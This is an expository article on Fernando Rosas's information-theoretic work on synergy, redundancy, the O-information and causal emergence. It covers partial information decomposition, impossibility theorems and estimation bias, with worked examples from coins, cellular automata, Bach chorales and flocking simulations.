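# Fernando Rosas on synergy, redundancy and the O-information

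## From 2010: dividing information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Fernando Rosas is a complexity scientist in the Department of Informatics at the University of Sussex. Much of his work concerns how to test whether a whole is more than the sum of its parts, a question that Riedl and Rosas (2026) pose explicitly in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. He looks for synergy, which is information that a group of variables carries jointly and that no smaller part of the group carries. His tools come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, and from a 2010 proposal for sorting information into kinds. Shannon's quantities are uncontroversial, but researchers still disagree about the sorting, including how much synergy there is in a pair of coins.

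### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits needed to specify its state:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. Two independent fair coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

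$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

The mutual information between two independent fair coins is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If the second coin always shows the same face as the first, the joint entropy drops to 1 bit and the mutual information rises to 1 bit.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the mutual information between X and Y within each value of a third variable Z, averaged over those values. It can be larger than the unconditional kind. Toss two fair coins, X₁ and X₂, and let Y record whether they differ. (Logicians call this function exclusive-or, or XOR.) Seeing X₁ alone leaves the odds on Y at fifty-fifty, so I(X₁;Y) = 0. For someone who has already seen X₂, however, X₁ settles the matter, so I(X₁;Y|X₂) = 1. A chain rule connects the two kinds:

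$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = I(X_2;Y) + I(X_1;Y|X_2) = 0 + 1.$$

The pair carries a full bit about Y, although neither coin carries any of it.

### Four unknowns and three equations

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to label that bit. Their framework, partial information decomposition (PID), starts from several source variables and one target, and splits what the sources tell about the target into non-overlapping parts called atoms. Two sources give four atoms. Redundancy (Red) is information available from either source. Each source may also have unique information (Un₁ and Un₂) that the other lacks. Synergy (Syn) is available only from both together. The atoms have to add up to Shannon's quantities:

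$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the last leaves Red − Syn. An older measure, interaction information, captures only this difference, with the sign reversed, so it is sometimes negative and can mislead. Williams and Beer constructed a distribution that has zero interaction information but, by their calculation, half a bit each of redundancy and synergy.

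Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, but in simple cases it is enough to also require that no atom be negative. Suppose Y is a fair coin and both sources are copies of it. Each source carries 1 bit about Y, and so does the pair. Adding X₂ to X₁ provides no more information about Y, so X₂'s unique information and the synergy are both zero. By symmetry, X₁ has no unique information either, so the 1 bit is all redundancy. In the XOR case, each source alone carries no information about Y, so the redundancy and unique information are zero and the joint bit is all synergy.

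In other cases, the equations have more than one solution. Suppose Y is 1 only when two fair coins both show 1 (the AND function). Each coin then carries 0.311 bits about Y, and the pair carries 0.811. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), building on an earlier observation by Goodwell and Kumar, explain in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* that the equations still hold if one subtracts an amount from each unique atom and adds the same amount to both redundancy and synergy. All the non-negative solutions therefore lie on a single line segment. For AND, redundancy can range from 0 to 0.311 bits and synergy from 0.189 to 0.5.

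Picking a point on the segment requires another rule. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking, for each outcome of the target, the smallest amount of information that any source gives about that outcome, then averaging over outcomes. The minimum-mutual-information rule, which is simpler and common, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). This picks the end of the segment where redundancy and synergy are largest.

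### The dispute over two coins

A simple example shows the problem with these rules. If the sources are two independent fair coin tosses and the target is the pair itself, Y = (X₁, X₂), each source carries 1 bit about the target and both together carry 2. The equations then make synergy equal to redundancy, and each source's unique information equal to 1 minus the redundancy, but they allow the redundancy to be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

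The minimum-mutual-information rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information from either coin. Williams and Beer's own measure gives the same result, which is odd because the coins are independent. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, argued that Williams and Beer's measure fails to capture the concept of redundancy. Each coin provides 1 bit about the target, but about a different half of it. They proposed what is now called the identity property, under which the redundancy that two sources carry about their own pair should equal the mutual information between them. For independent coins that is zero, so each source has 1 unique bit and there is no synergy.

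The identity property is intuitive here, but intuition does not settle the matter. Suppose two observers each see one coin. If both coins show 0, both observers know that at least one coin shows 0. That shared knowledge rules out one of the four possible outcomes and raises the probability of the true one from 1/4 to 1/3, which is worth log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. A later measure of redundancy, the shared-exclusion measure, formalises this idea. Its value lies in the middle of the segment, which is not obviously wrong. The disagreement is about what it means for two sources to carry the same information.

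### Synergy as what can be disclosed

Rosas's own proposal comes at the problem from the other side. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, define synergy first, and they borrow the definition from research on data privacy. Someone holds the joint state of all the sources and wants to publish something about it without giving away any single source. A channel is a rule, possibly with some randomness in it, that turns the joint state into a published output V. The only admissible channels are those whose output is statistically independent of each source taken alone. Synergy is the most that such an output can reveal about the target:

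$$S(X \to Y) = \max_{V \,\perp\, X_i \text{ for every } i} I(V;Y).$$

Standard linear programming finds the best channel. For two independent fair coins, it is always the XOR, whatever the target. In the disputed example, the channel therefore outputs whether the coins match. This gives no information about either coin alone but 1 bit about the pair, so the synergy is 1 bit. No admissible channel does better, because synergy in this sense cannot exceed the information one source adds once the other is known, which here is 1 bit.

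| Rule, applied to Y = (X₁, X₂) | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum mutual information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Identity property | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Synergistic disclosure | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Disclosure gives the same numbers as the minimum-mutual-information rule, but with a better justification. Rosas and colleagues explain that when the target is a copy of the sources, the measure gives a capacity, the most synergy that these sources could carry about any target. They concede that this view is heterodox. With *n* independent fair coins, for example, publishing whether each neighbouring pair matches reveals *n* − 1 of the *n* bits without revealing any individual coin. Variables that do not interact therefore have a great deal of this kind of synergy, so its presence does not show that the parts influence one another.

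For AND, the disclosure decomposition gives 0.311 bits of synergy, no unique information, and 0.5 bits in the atom that corresponds loosely to redundancy. These add up to the correct total of 0.811 bits, but redundancy plus unique information should equal the 0.311 bits that each source carries, and here they come to 0.5. Some atoms can also be negative. Strictly, then, this is not a PID in Williams and Beer's sense, and its main contribution is a definition of synergy with a concrete meaning. In a test on randomly drawn distributions, four established measures of synergy correlated with one another above 0.94, while disclosure correlated with them at only about 0.70 and tended to give lower values.

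Researchers have continued to look for concrete meanings within standard PID. In *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain*, Tian and Shamai (2025) link PID synergy to a communications engineering problem in which one sender transmits to several receivers. They show that synergy either equals the gain from cooperation on the corresponding channel or is a lower bound on that gain.

### More sources, and three impossibility theorems

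With more than two sources, atoms of mixed kinds appear, such as the information available either from source 1 alone or from sources 2 and 3 jointly. The number of atoms is a Dedekind number (a fast-growing sequence from combinatorics) minus two, which gives 4, 18, 166 and 7,579 atoms for two, three, four and five sources. The corresponding numbers of equations are only 3, 7, 15 and 31. For eight sources, Williams and Beer counted more than 5 × 10²² atoms.

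*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) showed that, given Williams and Beer's basic axioms, the identity property and non-negative atoms are incompatible once there are three or more sources. Researchers wanted the identity property to remove the spurious redundant bit between independent coins. They wanted non-negative atoms because it is hard to say what a negative amount of information would be, and because avoiding negative values had been a selling point of PID from the start. The result was an early setback for the hope that a list of reasonable requirements would single out one measure.

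The proof takes as its sources two independent fair coin flips, X₁ and X₂, and their XOR, X₃. The target is all three together. Any two sources determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits and is a relabelling of any pair. Any two sources are also independent, so the identity property sets the redundancy of every pair to zero. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, and without redundancy these add up to 3 bits. The target has only 2, so one atom must be −1 bit or lower.

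In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (December 2025), Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues proved that the inconsistency does not depend on the identity property, which concerns a special case. Non-negativity is also incompatible with two other requirements, each of which extends a standard feature of Shannon's theory. The first, the target chain rule, requires redundancy about a two-part target to equal redundancy about one part plus redundancy about the other part once the first is known. This rule is attractive because it allows reasoning about a complicated target one step at a time, as mutual information does. The second, invariance under invertible transformations, means that relabelling the outcomes changes nothing. For example, uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

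This example again uses two coins, X₁ and X₂, as the sources. The target consists of X₁ and W, where W is the XOR of the two coins.

- Take X₁ first. The source X₂ carries nothing about X₁, so there is no redundancy. Once X₁ is known, the source X₁ has nothing left to tell about W, so there is again no redundancy. The total is 0.
- Take W first. Neither coin alone carries anything about W. Once W is known, however, each coin determines the other, so both sources fully reveal X₁. The total is 1 bit.

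The two calculations differ only in the order of the target's parts. Swapping that order is an invertible transformation, so the two totals should be equal.

Any two of these three properties can hold together, so PID is still possible if one is given up. Williams and Beer's measure gives up the target chain rule. The shared-exclusion measure keeps it but allows negative atoms, and in the XOR case it gives a redundancy of −0.585 bits. Its supporters interpret this as misinformation. If both coins show 0, the observers' shared knowledge that at least one coin shows 0 lowers the probability of the true XOR value from 1/2 to 1/3. This interpretation is coherent, but Matthias and colleagues show that their theorem still holds when non-negativity is replaced with two far weaker demands: a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share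 all the information about it. A measure that keeps the other two properties must therefore violate at least one of these demands.

In October 2026, Gutknecht, one of the same team, added a further conflict. In *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, Gutknecht (2026) asks how to decompose what the remaining sources add when an analyst already knows some of them. The analyst could regroup the atoms of the full decomposition, or recompute the decomposition for each value of the known sources and average the results, as in conditional mutual information. Ideally the answers would match, and Gutknecht proves that they always do if and only if redundancy obeys a "source chain rule". For three or more sources, no PID can satisfy that rule and also have non-negative atoms. In the counterexample, one source carries no information about the target but determines which of two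 other sources copies the target while the other stays constant. Once the first source is known, the rule requires that the other two share no information about the target, but non-negativity requires that they share some.

Riedl and Rosas accept the incompatibilities and conclude that no measure is "universally preferable" and that the choice should depend on the problem and the data. For example, some measures work only for discrete variables, while the minimum-mutual-information rule is the standard choice for Gaussian ones. They also note that many formulations agree in practice, and recommend that analysts check how robust their results are to the choices they make.

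This is sensible advice, but it means that the amount of synergy depends on the chosen decomposition as well as the data. Among non-negative two-source decompositions, the synergy is fixed for XOR, can vary by about 0.3 bits for AND, and can take any value from 0 to 1 bit for the pair of coins. Two of Rosas's other proposals largely avoid the need to choose. The O-information measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, and the definition of emergence in *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses PID atoms but requires only a few basic properties of them.

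## 2019: the O-information

PID needs a target variable for the others to predict, and many systems have no obvious one. In a choir, for example, no single voice is the natural target. The O-information treats all variables alike, so it needs no target. Rosas introduced it in 2019 with Pedro Mediano, Michael Gastpar and Henrik Jensen, a year after a paper on self-organisation that contained much of the idea.

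### Order in a row of cells

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2018) argued in *An information-theoretic approach to self-organisation* that falling entropy, which researchers had often taken as a sign that a system is organising itself, is not enough to show it. Unconnected damped oscillators all come to rest, so their joint entropy falls to zero, but nobody would call the result organised, because the oscillators never interacted. They proposed measuring the randomness that the parts of a system share, and defined a system as self-organising when this quantity grows.

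They tried this on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They ran rows of up to 17 cells from every possible starting state, then calculated how well the best group of *L* cells predicts one further cell.

Under rule 232, each cell adopts the majority value among itself and its neighbours. Two nearby cells then provide most of the information available for predicting another cell, and further cells add little, which is typical of redundancy. Rule 30, a source of pseudo-random numbers, does the opposite. Groups of fewer than 8 cells predict nothing about another cell, but groups of 15 predict it almost perfectly. Rule 90, which sets each cell to the XOR of its two neighbours, is the extreme case. From the second step on, any 16 of the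 17 cells are independent of one another, but together they determine the last one exactly.

This method requires searching through all the groups of each size and produces a curve. The O-information summarizes the same contrast in a single number with far fewer calculations, and the two approaches agree well on randomly generated binary systems.

### Two ways to count interdependence

In *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019) start by dividing up a system's capacity. An observer who knows only that there are *n* binary variables needs *n* bits to specify their joint state, but one who also knows the probability distribution needs only H(X) bits on average, where X stands for all the variables together. The remaining *n* − H(X) bits measure how strongly the distribution constrains the system by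 ruling out some states or making them unlikely.

Some constraints concern single variables. A biased coin has 1 − H(Xⱼ) bits of constraint whatever the other coins do. Subtracting all these individual constraints from the total leaves the collective ones, and this remainder is the total correlation (TC):

$$TC = [n - H(X)] - \sum_{j}[1 - H(X_j)] = \sum_{j} H(X_j) - H(X).$$

The entropy likewise has a private and a shared part. Write X₋ⱼ for every variable except Xⱼ. Then H(Xⱼ|X₋ⱼ) is the part of Xⱼ's entropy that the others cannot predict, so an observer has to measure Xⱼ itself to learn it. Subtracting these private parts from the joint entropy leaves the shared randomness, or dual total correlation (DTC):

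$$DTC = H(X) - \sum_{j} H(X_j|X_{-j}).$$

The 2019 paper calls this binding entropy, and it is the quantity that the earlier paper tracked in cellular automata. For two variables, TC and DTC both equal the mutual information. With three or more they can differ, and the O-information (Ω) is the difference:

$$\Omega = TC - DTC = (n-2)H(X) + \sum_{j}\left[H(X_j) - H(X_{-j})\right].$$

The second form follows because H(Xⱼ|X₋ⱼ) equals H(X) − H(X₋ⱼ). It contains only 2*n* + 1 entropies, so a system of twenty variables needs 41. Adding TC and DTC instead gives the S-information, Σ, which measures the strength of the interdependence whatever its kind. Σ equals the sum of the mutual information between each variable and the rest of the system.

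Rosas and colleagues justify subtracting DTC from TC with Occam's razor. Both quantities describe the same interdependence, TC as constraints and DTC as shared randomness, and the smaller one is the more economical description. They call a system redundancy-dominated when Ω is positive, because shared randomness is then more economical, and synergy-dominated when Ω is negative, because constraints are.

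### Copies and parity

Simple cases show why these names fit. If three variables are copies of one fair coin, their separate entropies add up to 3 bits and their joint entropy is 1 bit, so TC is 2. Each variable is predictable from the others, which leaves no private randomness, so DTC equals the joint entropy, 1, and Ω is +1. If X₁ and X₂ are instead independent fair coins and X₃ is their XOR, the separate entropies still add up to 3 bits, but the joint entropy is 2, so TC is 1. Any two variables determine the third, so DTC again equals the joint entropy, 2, and Ω is −1.

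Many copies of the same information push Ω up, while a few constraints that each tie many variables together push it down. Keeping *n* coins identical takes *n* − 1 constraints (the second must match the first, the third must match the second, and so on) and leaves one bit of randomness, which all the coins share. In an *n*-bit XOR, *n* − 1 coins are free and the last makes the number of 1s even. This single constraint is worth 1 bit, but it involves every variable, so each is predictable from the rest and all *n* − 1 bits of randomness count as shared.

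| System of fair coins | TC | DTC | Ω | Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit copy | 2 | 1 | +1 | 3 |
| Three-bit XOR | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| *n*-bit copy | *n* − 1 | 1 | *n* − 2 | *n* |
| *n*-bit XOR | 1 | *n* − 1 | 2 − *n* | *n* |
| Copy triple plus unrelated XOR triple | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Rosas and colleagues proved that the O-information, Ω, of *n* binary variables lies between 2 − *n* and *n* − 2, and that only XORs reach the minimum and only copies reach the maximum. Rule 90 in a row of 17 cells produces exactly the XOR arrangement, with Ω = −15.

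Interaction information, the older measure of the balance between redundancy and synergy, equals Ω for three variables under the 2019 paper's sign convention (the reverse of Williams and Beer's). For larger XORs, its sign flips with each added variable. It is −1 for three variables, +1 for four and −1 for five. Since it is +1 for copies of any number of variables, it cannot distinguish a four-bit XOR from a four-bit copy. Ω avoids this problem because it is always a sum of three-way interaction informations between single variables and blocks of variables, and three-way interaction information has a clear meaning.

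Values of Ω near its extremes also restrict how much information pairs of variables can share. With five binary variables, Ω ranges from −3 to 3. At 2.5, every pair must share at least half a bit, and at −2.5, no pair can share more than half a bit. Between −2 and 2, these bounds don't constrain any individual pair.

In 1994, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a measure of brain complexity meant to pick out systems with independent small parts and an integrated whole. Rosas and colleagues found that its correlation with Σ is above 0.97 on random distributions. It also takes the same value for the three-bit copy and the three-bit XOR, so it measures the strength of interdependence but doesn't pick out the systems it was designed to identify.

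### Bach's voices and Corelli's strings

Rosas and colleagues first applied the O-information to Baroque harmony, using four-voice chorales by Johann Sebastian Bach and four-part string pieces by Arcangelo Corelli. They kept the pieces in major keys and transposed them all to C major. At each time step, every part has one of 13 values, either one of the twelve notes or silence. This gave about 40,000 chords for Bach and 80,000 for Corelli, and they estimated probabilities by counting how often each chord occurred. They used logarithms to base 13 and called the unit a "mut", for musical bit, so one part has an entropy of at most 1 mut.

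Ω was negative for Bach and positive for Corelli. To find out which parts were responsible, Rosas and his colleagues calculated each pair's local O-information, which is the mutual information between the two parts minus their conditional mutual information given the other two. It is negative for all six pairs of Bach's voices, from −0.02 to −0.05 muts. The alto and tenor, for example, share 0.17 muts, but 0.22 given the soprano and bass. In Corelli, the viola and cello share 0.63 muts, but only 0.46 given the violins, so their local O-information is +0.17, the largest in the study. The two violins are the only Corelli pair with a negative value, −0.04.

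The Corelli result arises because many of these pieces have only three parts, two soloists and a bass line, and the viola and cello both play the bass line. The explanation for Bach is more speculative. Baroque composers wanted each voice to contribute something of its own, but unrelated melodies might have sounded bad together. Synergy would let the voices differ and still sound good together, because it constrains the chord as a whole while leaving any two voices fairly free.

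The effects are small, however. With four parts, Ω is the sum of the local values for any two pairs that do not overlap, so the published figures imply about −0.07 muts for Bach and +0.13 for Corelli, on a scale from −2 to 2. The paper's description of the chorales as "strongly synergistic" is generous. These figures are also averages over very different chords. A follow-up by Scagliarini, Marinazzo and colleagues, *Quantifying high-order interdependencies on individual patterns via the local O-information* (2021), defines a value for each individual state of the system, whose mean is Ω. (Confusingly, this is also called local O-information.)

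### Cancellation and gradients

Ω is the net balance between redundancy and synergy, and it adds across independent subsystems, so the two can cancel. A copy triple beside an unrelated XOR triple has Ω = 1 − 1 = 0, the same as six independent coins. Σ distinguishes these two cases, since it is 6 bits for the triples and 0 for the coins. But three separate pairs of matching coins also have Ω = 0 and Σ = 6 bits, and they contain no synergy. Redundancy and synergy can also coexist within the same variables, in which case there are no separate subsystems to find.

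*Gradients of O-information* (Scagliarini, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2023), which Rosas co-wrote, offers a way to locate the two kinds of dependence. A variable's gradient is the Ω of the whole system minus the Ω of the system without that variable. In the copy-plus-XOR example, removing one copy leaves a matching pair (Ω = 0) and the XOR (Ω = −1), so the gradient is 0 − (−1) = +1. Removing one of the XOR variables leaves two independent coins (Ω = 0) and the copy triple (Ω = +1), so the gradient is 0 − 1 = −1. In the system of three matching pairs, every gradient is zero. Gradients therefore distinguish these two systems, which have the same Ω and Σ.

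The limits on the gradient are asymmetric. In a binary system, adding one variable can raise Ω by at most 1 bit but can lower it by as much as *n* − 2 bits. Synergy can therefore appear all at once with a single variable, while redundancy has to build up gradually. For example, adding the last variable of an *n*-bit XOR lowers Ω by the full *n* − 2 bits, because the other variables are independent without it.

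Second-order gradients measure how much the presence of one variable changes the gradient of another. Scagliarini and colleagues applied both first- and second-order gradients to 14 US macroeconomic series covering 244 quarters from 1959 to 2020. Seven of the series had significantly positive first-order gradients, with employee compensation the highest at 0.59. Only private domestic investment had a significantly negative one, at −0.26. The second-order gradients, however, were mostly negative, so the data looked mostly synergistic when analyzed by p​airs, although they had looked mostly redundant when analyzed by single variables. Gross domestic product had synergistic links with four other series even though its own gradient was not significant.

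### When small samples look synergistic

With real data, analysts have to estimate the probabilities, and small samples make entropies look too low because they miss rare combinations of values. The joint entropy of all the variables is usually underestimated most, since it involves the most combinations. It enters Ω with a positive sign, so underestimating it pushes Ω towards synergy.

Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Bias in O-Information Estimation* by simulating three independent variables, for which Ω should be zero. With 10,000 samples and 50 bins per variable, the average estimate was about −3.11 bits, closer to the theoretical minimum of −5.64 than to zero. The error went the other way in fully synergistic triplets, so small samples can make independent variables look synergistic and can also lead to underestimates of strong synergy.

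A standard correction for entropy estimates removed part of the bias. The authors still recommend simulating independent variables with the same sample size and number of bins to see what value chance would produce. For health data on 1,684 participants in the Young Finns Study, this baseline was −0.377 bits before correction and −0.142 after. Of the 20 most synergistic triplets, 18 included a ratio, which is synergistic by arithmetic because computing it takes both inputs. After the authors excluded ratios, sums and means, the most synergistic triplet was three blood-lipid measures, with −0.691 bits before correction and −0.592 after, well below the baseline.

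The same check would be useful for the Bach result. Four parts with 13 values each allow 28,561 chords, the sample contains only 40,000, and the study used uncorrected frequencies. Its tiny standard errors reflect random scatter and don't rule out bias. Bach presumably used only a fraction of the possible chords, which would lessen the problem, but −0.07 is close enough to zero that a baseline matters.

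PID has a similar weakness. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found that small samples bias estimates of synergy much more than estimates of redundancy. Their corrections removed large biases in synergy estimates from brain recordings of mice, monkeys and humans.

### Why subtract DTC from TC?

Many other combinations of entropies are possible, so the choice of TC − DTC could seem arbitrary. Rosas, Gutknecht and colleagues (2025) gave a principled reason for it in *Characterising high-order interdependence via entropic conjugation*. They consider every measure that is a weighted sum of entropies, ignores how the variables are labelled, and is zero when the variables are independent. Any such measure is a weighted sum of building blocks u₁, u₂, …, uₙ₋₁. The block uₖ is the mutual information between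 two variables given *k* − 1 others, averaged over all possible choices. Blocks with low *k* capture dependence that is visible in small groups, and blocks with high *k* capture dependence that appears only given many other variables. In these terms:

$$TC = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\,u_k, \qquad DTC = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}k\,u_k, \qquad \Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-2k)\,u_k.$$

With three variables, Ω is u₁ − u₂. The copy has u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, and the XOR has u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1. With five variables, the weights on u₁ through u₄ in Ω are 3, 1, −1 and −3.

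Entropic conjugation exchanges low-order and high-order terms. Wherever a mutual information is conditional on some of the remaining variables, the operation makes it conditional on the others instead, which turns uₖ into uₙ₋ₖ. TC and DTC then change places, Σ stays the same and Ω changes sign. Rosas and colleagues proved that conjugation swaps redundancy and synergy in any decomposition that fits the PID framework, so the result does not depend on the disputed choice of a redundancy measure.

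Ω gives the two sides equal and opposite weights. Interaction information does too when *n* is odd, but it requires the entropy of every subset of the variables, which is over a million entropies for *n* = 20. Rosas and colleagues proved that Ω is the only such measure, up to scaling, whose number of entropy terms grows linearly with *n*.

The proof uses the fact that each uₖ combines the average entropies of groups of *k* − 1, *k* and *k* + 1 variables. There are only *n* groups of size 1 and *n* of size *n* − 1, but the number of intermediate groups grows rapidly with *n*, so a measure that is easy to compute must make their entropies cancel. They cancel only if the weights change linearly with *k*. Linear weights that change sign when *k* and *n* − *k* are swapped must be a constant multiple of *n* − 2*k*, which gives Ω, while those that stay the same must be constant, which gives Σ. TC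 and DTC are just as easy to compute, but TC gives more weight to low-order dependence and DTC to high-order dependence.

The theorem does not show that Ω is better than measures outside this class. The class excludes definitions of redundancy and synergy that are not weighted sums of entropies, as well as measures that single out one variable as a target. One of these is the redundancy-synergy index, which adds up what each source tells about a target Y and subtracts what they tell jointly:

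$$RSI(X;Y) = \sum_j I(X_j;Y) - I(X;Y).$$

Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar (2024), in *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence*, show that this index equals Ω for two sources and one target, Y. With more sources, it equals the Ω of the sources and target together minus the Ω of the sources given the target. The index is positive when a model in which the sources are linked only through Y fits the data better than a model in which independent sources jointly determine Y. Ω is a sum of similar comparisons, each with a different variable as the target.

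Suppose Y is the XOR of four independent coins. The five variables together have Ω = −3. Given Y, the four coins form a four-bit XOR with Ω = −2, so the index is −3 − (−2) = −1. With more coins, the index stays at −1 because Y is still only one bit, while Ω keeps falling as the dependence among the coins given Y grows.

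## From 2020: defining emergence through synergy

The position of a flock depends entirely on the positions of its birds, but it may still help predict something that no single bird's position helps predict. Rosas treats this possibility as the core of emergence, so he bases his account on synergy, specifically synergy about the system's own future.

### An apparent paradox

Philosophers call a property strongly emergent when it depends entirely on a system's parts yet has effects the parts cannot account for. This sounds contradictory, and the philosopher Mark Bedau called it "uncomfortably like magic". He proposed a weaker kind of emergence, in which the parts account for everything but the only way to work out the result is to simulate them step by step.

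In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating a feature's dependence on the parts from its predictive power. The dependence is static, since the full state of the parts at time *t*, Xₜ, determines the feature Vₜ at that same time (apart from any measurement noise). Someone who knows Xₜ therefore gains nothing from also knowing Vₜ, and such a feature is called supervenient. Predictive power is dynamic because it concerns the information Vₜ gives about the system at a later time *t*′. A feature can depend wholly on the parts now and still predict something that no part predicts on its own.

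The solution works because it compares the whole with the parts taken separately. An observer who tracks all the parts jointly always predicts at least as well as one who tracks only the feature, so, as Rosas and colleagues say, a reductionist can accept the theory without giving up reductionism. The theory is about prediction and does not address whether the parts explain the whole, the question that matters in the philosopher David Chalmers's version of strong emergence.

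### The definition and the theorem

Formally, a supervenient feature shows causal emergence of order *k* when

$$\text{Un}^{(k)}(V_t; X_{t'} \mid X_t) > 0.$$

The left side is the unique information in Vₜ, meaning information about the system's future that no group of *k* or fewer parts provides on its own. Order 1 compares the feature with single parts. Order 2 also compares it with pairs, so the condition is harder to satisfy.

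The central theorem states that a system has an emergent feature of order *k* if and only if its parts carry synergy about its future that no group of *k* or fewer of them carries. One direction of the proof uses the complete state Xₜ as the feature. Its unique information relative to its parts equals this synergy, so positive synergy guarantees at least one emergent feature. The other direction relies on every supervenient feature being a processed version of the complete state. Processing cannot add information, so no feature's unique information can exceed the synergy.

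Rosas and colleagues therefore call this synergy the system's emergence capacity. If it is zero, the system has no emergent features to find. A positive value guarantees that one exists, but the proof supplies only the complete state, and in practice researchers want a feature that is shorter to describe.

### Parity as an emergent feature

A simple example is a system of *n* random bits, whose parity is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. At each step, the system moves to a random string of bits, which has the same parity as the old one with probability 0.9. Knowing the current parity leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next parity, the same as for the biased coin described earlier. Parity therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about its own future, although no single bit carries any.

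Rosas and colleagues turn this comparison into a practical score, Ψ:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t'}) - \sum_j I(X_t^j;V_{t'}).$$

Here Ψ is 0.53 − 0 = 0.53 bits. Like the O-information, it subtracts parts from a whole. Computing it requires only the mutual information between pairs of variables, so it is practical for large systems. A positive value is enough to establish emergence.

In this system, even knowing the complete present state doesn't help predict any single future bit. The present parity predicts only the future parity. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling and compare such a feature to a "statistical ghost" that persists without any individual part influencing it.

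In a variant of the example, the current parity sets the next value of the first bit, and all the other bits are fresh coin flips. Parity now predicts an individual part perfectly, although no single bit does. This is downward causation, an influence of the whole on a part. Two companion scores separate the cases:

$$\Delta = \max_j \Big[ I(X_{t'}^j;V_t) - \sum_k I(X_{t'}^j;X_t^k) \Big], \qquad \Gamma = \max_j I(X_{t'}^j;V_t).$$

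A positive Δ establishes downward causation. A positive Ψ together with a Γ of zero establishes causal decoupling.

| System, with parity as the feature | Ψ | Δ | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity persists with probability 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity sets the first bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second system, Ψ is zero even though there is emergence. The fresh coin flips make the next parity random, so the current parity doesn't predict it. A positive Ψ is therefore sufficient for emergence but not necessary.

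The two kinds of emergence also correspond to atoms in integrated information decomposition (ΦID), an extension of PID to several targets. PID treats a system's future as one target, which gives four atoms for two parts. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) explains that ΦID also sorts the information by how the future parts hold it, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. Information that is synergistic both now and later accounts for causal decoupling. Information that is synergistic now but available from individual parts later accounts for downward causation. Their sum is the emergence capacity.

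### Gliders and a monkey's wrist

Rosas and colleagues tested Ψ on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Small patterns called particles can move across the grid and collide. The team set up collisions on a 15 × 15 grid between particles of randomly chosen types and positions. They ran 50,000 simulations of 1,000 steps each. The feature recorded which types of particle were present, regardless of where they were.

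The particle types at the start carried 0.99 bits about those at the end. Subtracting the contributions of the individual cells gave a Ψ of 0.58. Γ was only 0.009, so the particles may be close to causally decoupled from the cells. However, single cells are a weak comparison. A glider, one of the particles used, has five live cells, so one cell naturally carries little information about it.

The second test used recordings from macaques reaching for objects. The parts were 64 electrode channels on the left side of the brain, and motion capture tracked the right wrist. The team trained a decoder to estimate the wrist position from the 64 channels and used its output as the feature, because that output depends only on those channels. The measured wrist position could not be used because the electrodes miss some of the brain activity that drives it, and a signal unrelated to the system can have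 a positive Ψ simply by predicting itself.

On data held back from training, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049 at a delay of 8 milliseconds. A wrist barely moves in 8 milliseconds, so much of that Ψ value probably reflects smooth movement. Ψ stayed positive for delays of up to about 0.2 seconds. Rosas and colleagues present the analysis as a proof of concept.

### How redundancy masks emergence

Ψ can miss emergence when the parts carry the same information. Suppose ten birds each carry the same 0.3 bits about the flock's next position. The formula subtracts 3 bits, although the birds together provide only 0.3. With *n* parts, it can subtract shared information up to *n* times.

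The 2020 paper shows the effect in a simulation of ten "boids", artificial birds that steer towards the flock's centre, align with their neighbours and avoid the nearest one. The feature was the flock's centre of mass. Ψ was positive only when avoidance was moderate. With strong avoidance, the flock broke up and its centre no longer predicted its own movement well. With no avoidance, the centre was highly predictable, but the boids moved so similarly that their summed contributions were larger still.

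In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) add the excess back in stages. The first correction adds *n* − 1 times the information that all the parts share, and later ones deal with smaller groups. They repeated the flocking simulation and also analysed six recordings of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a tank.

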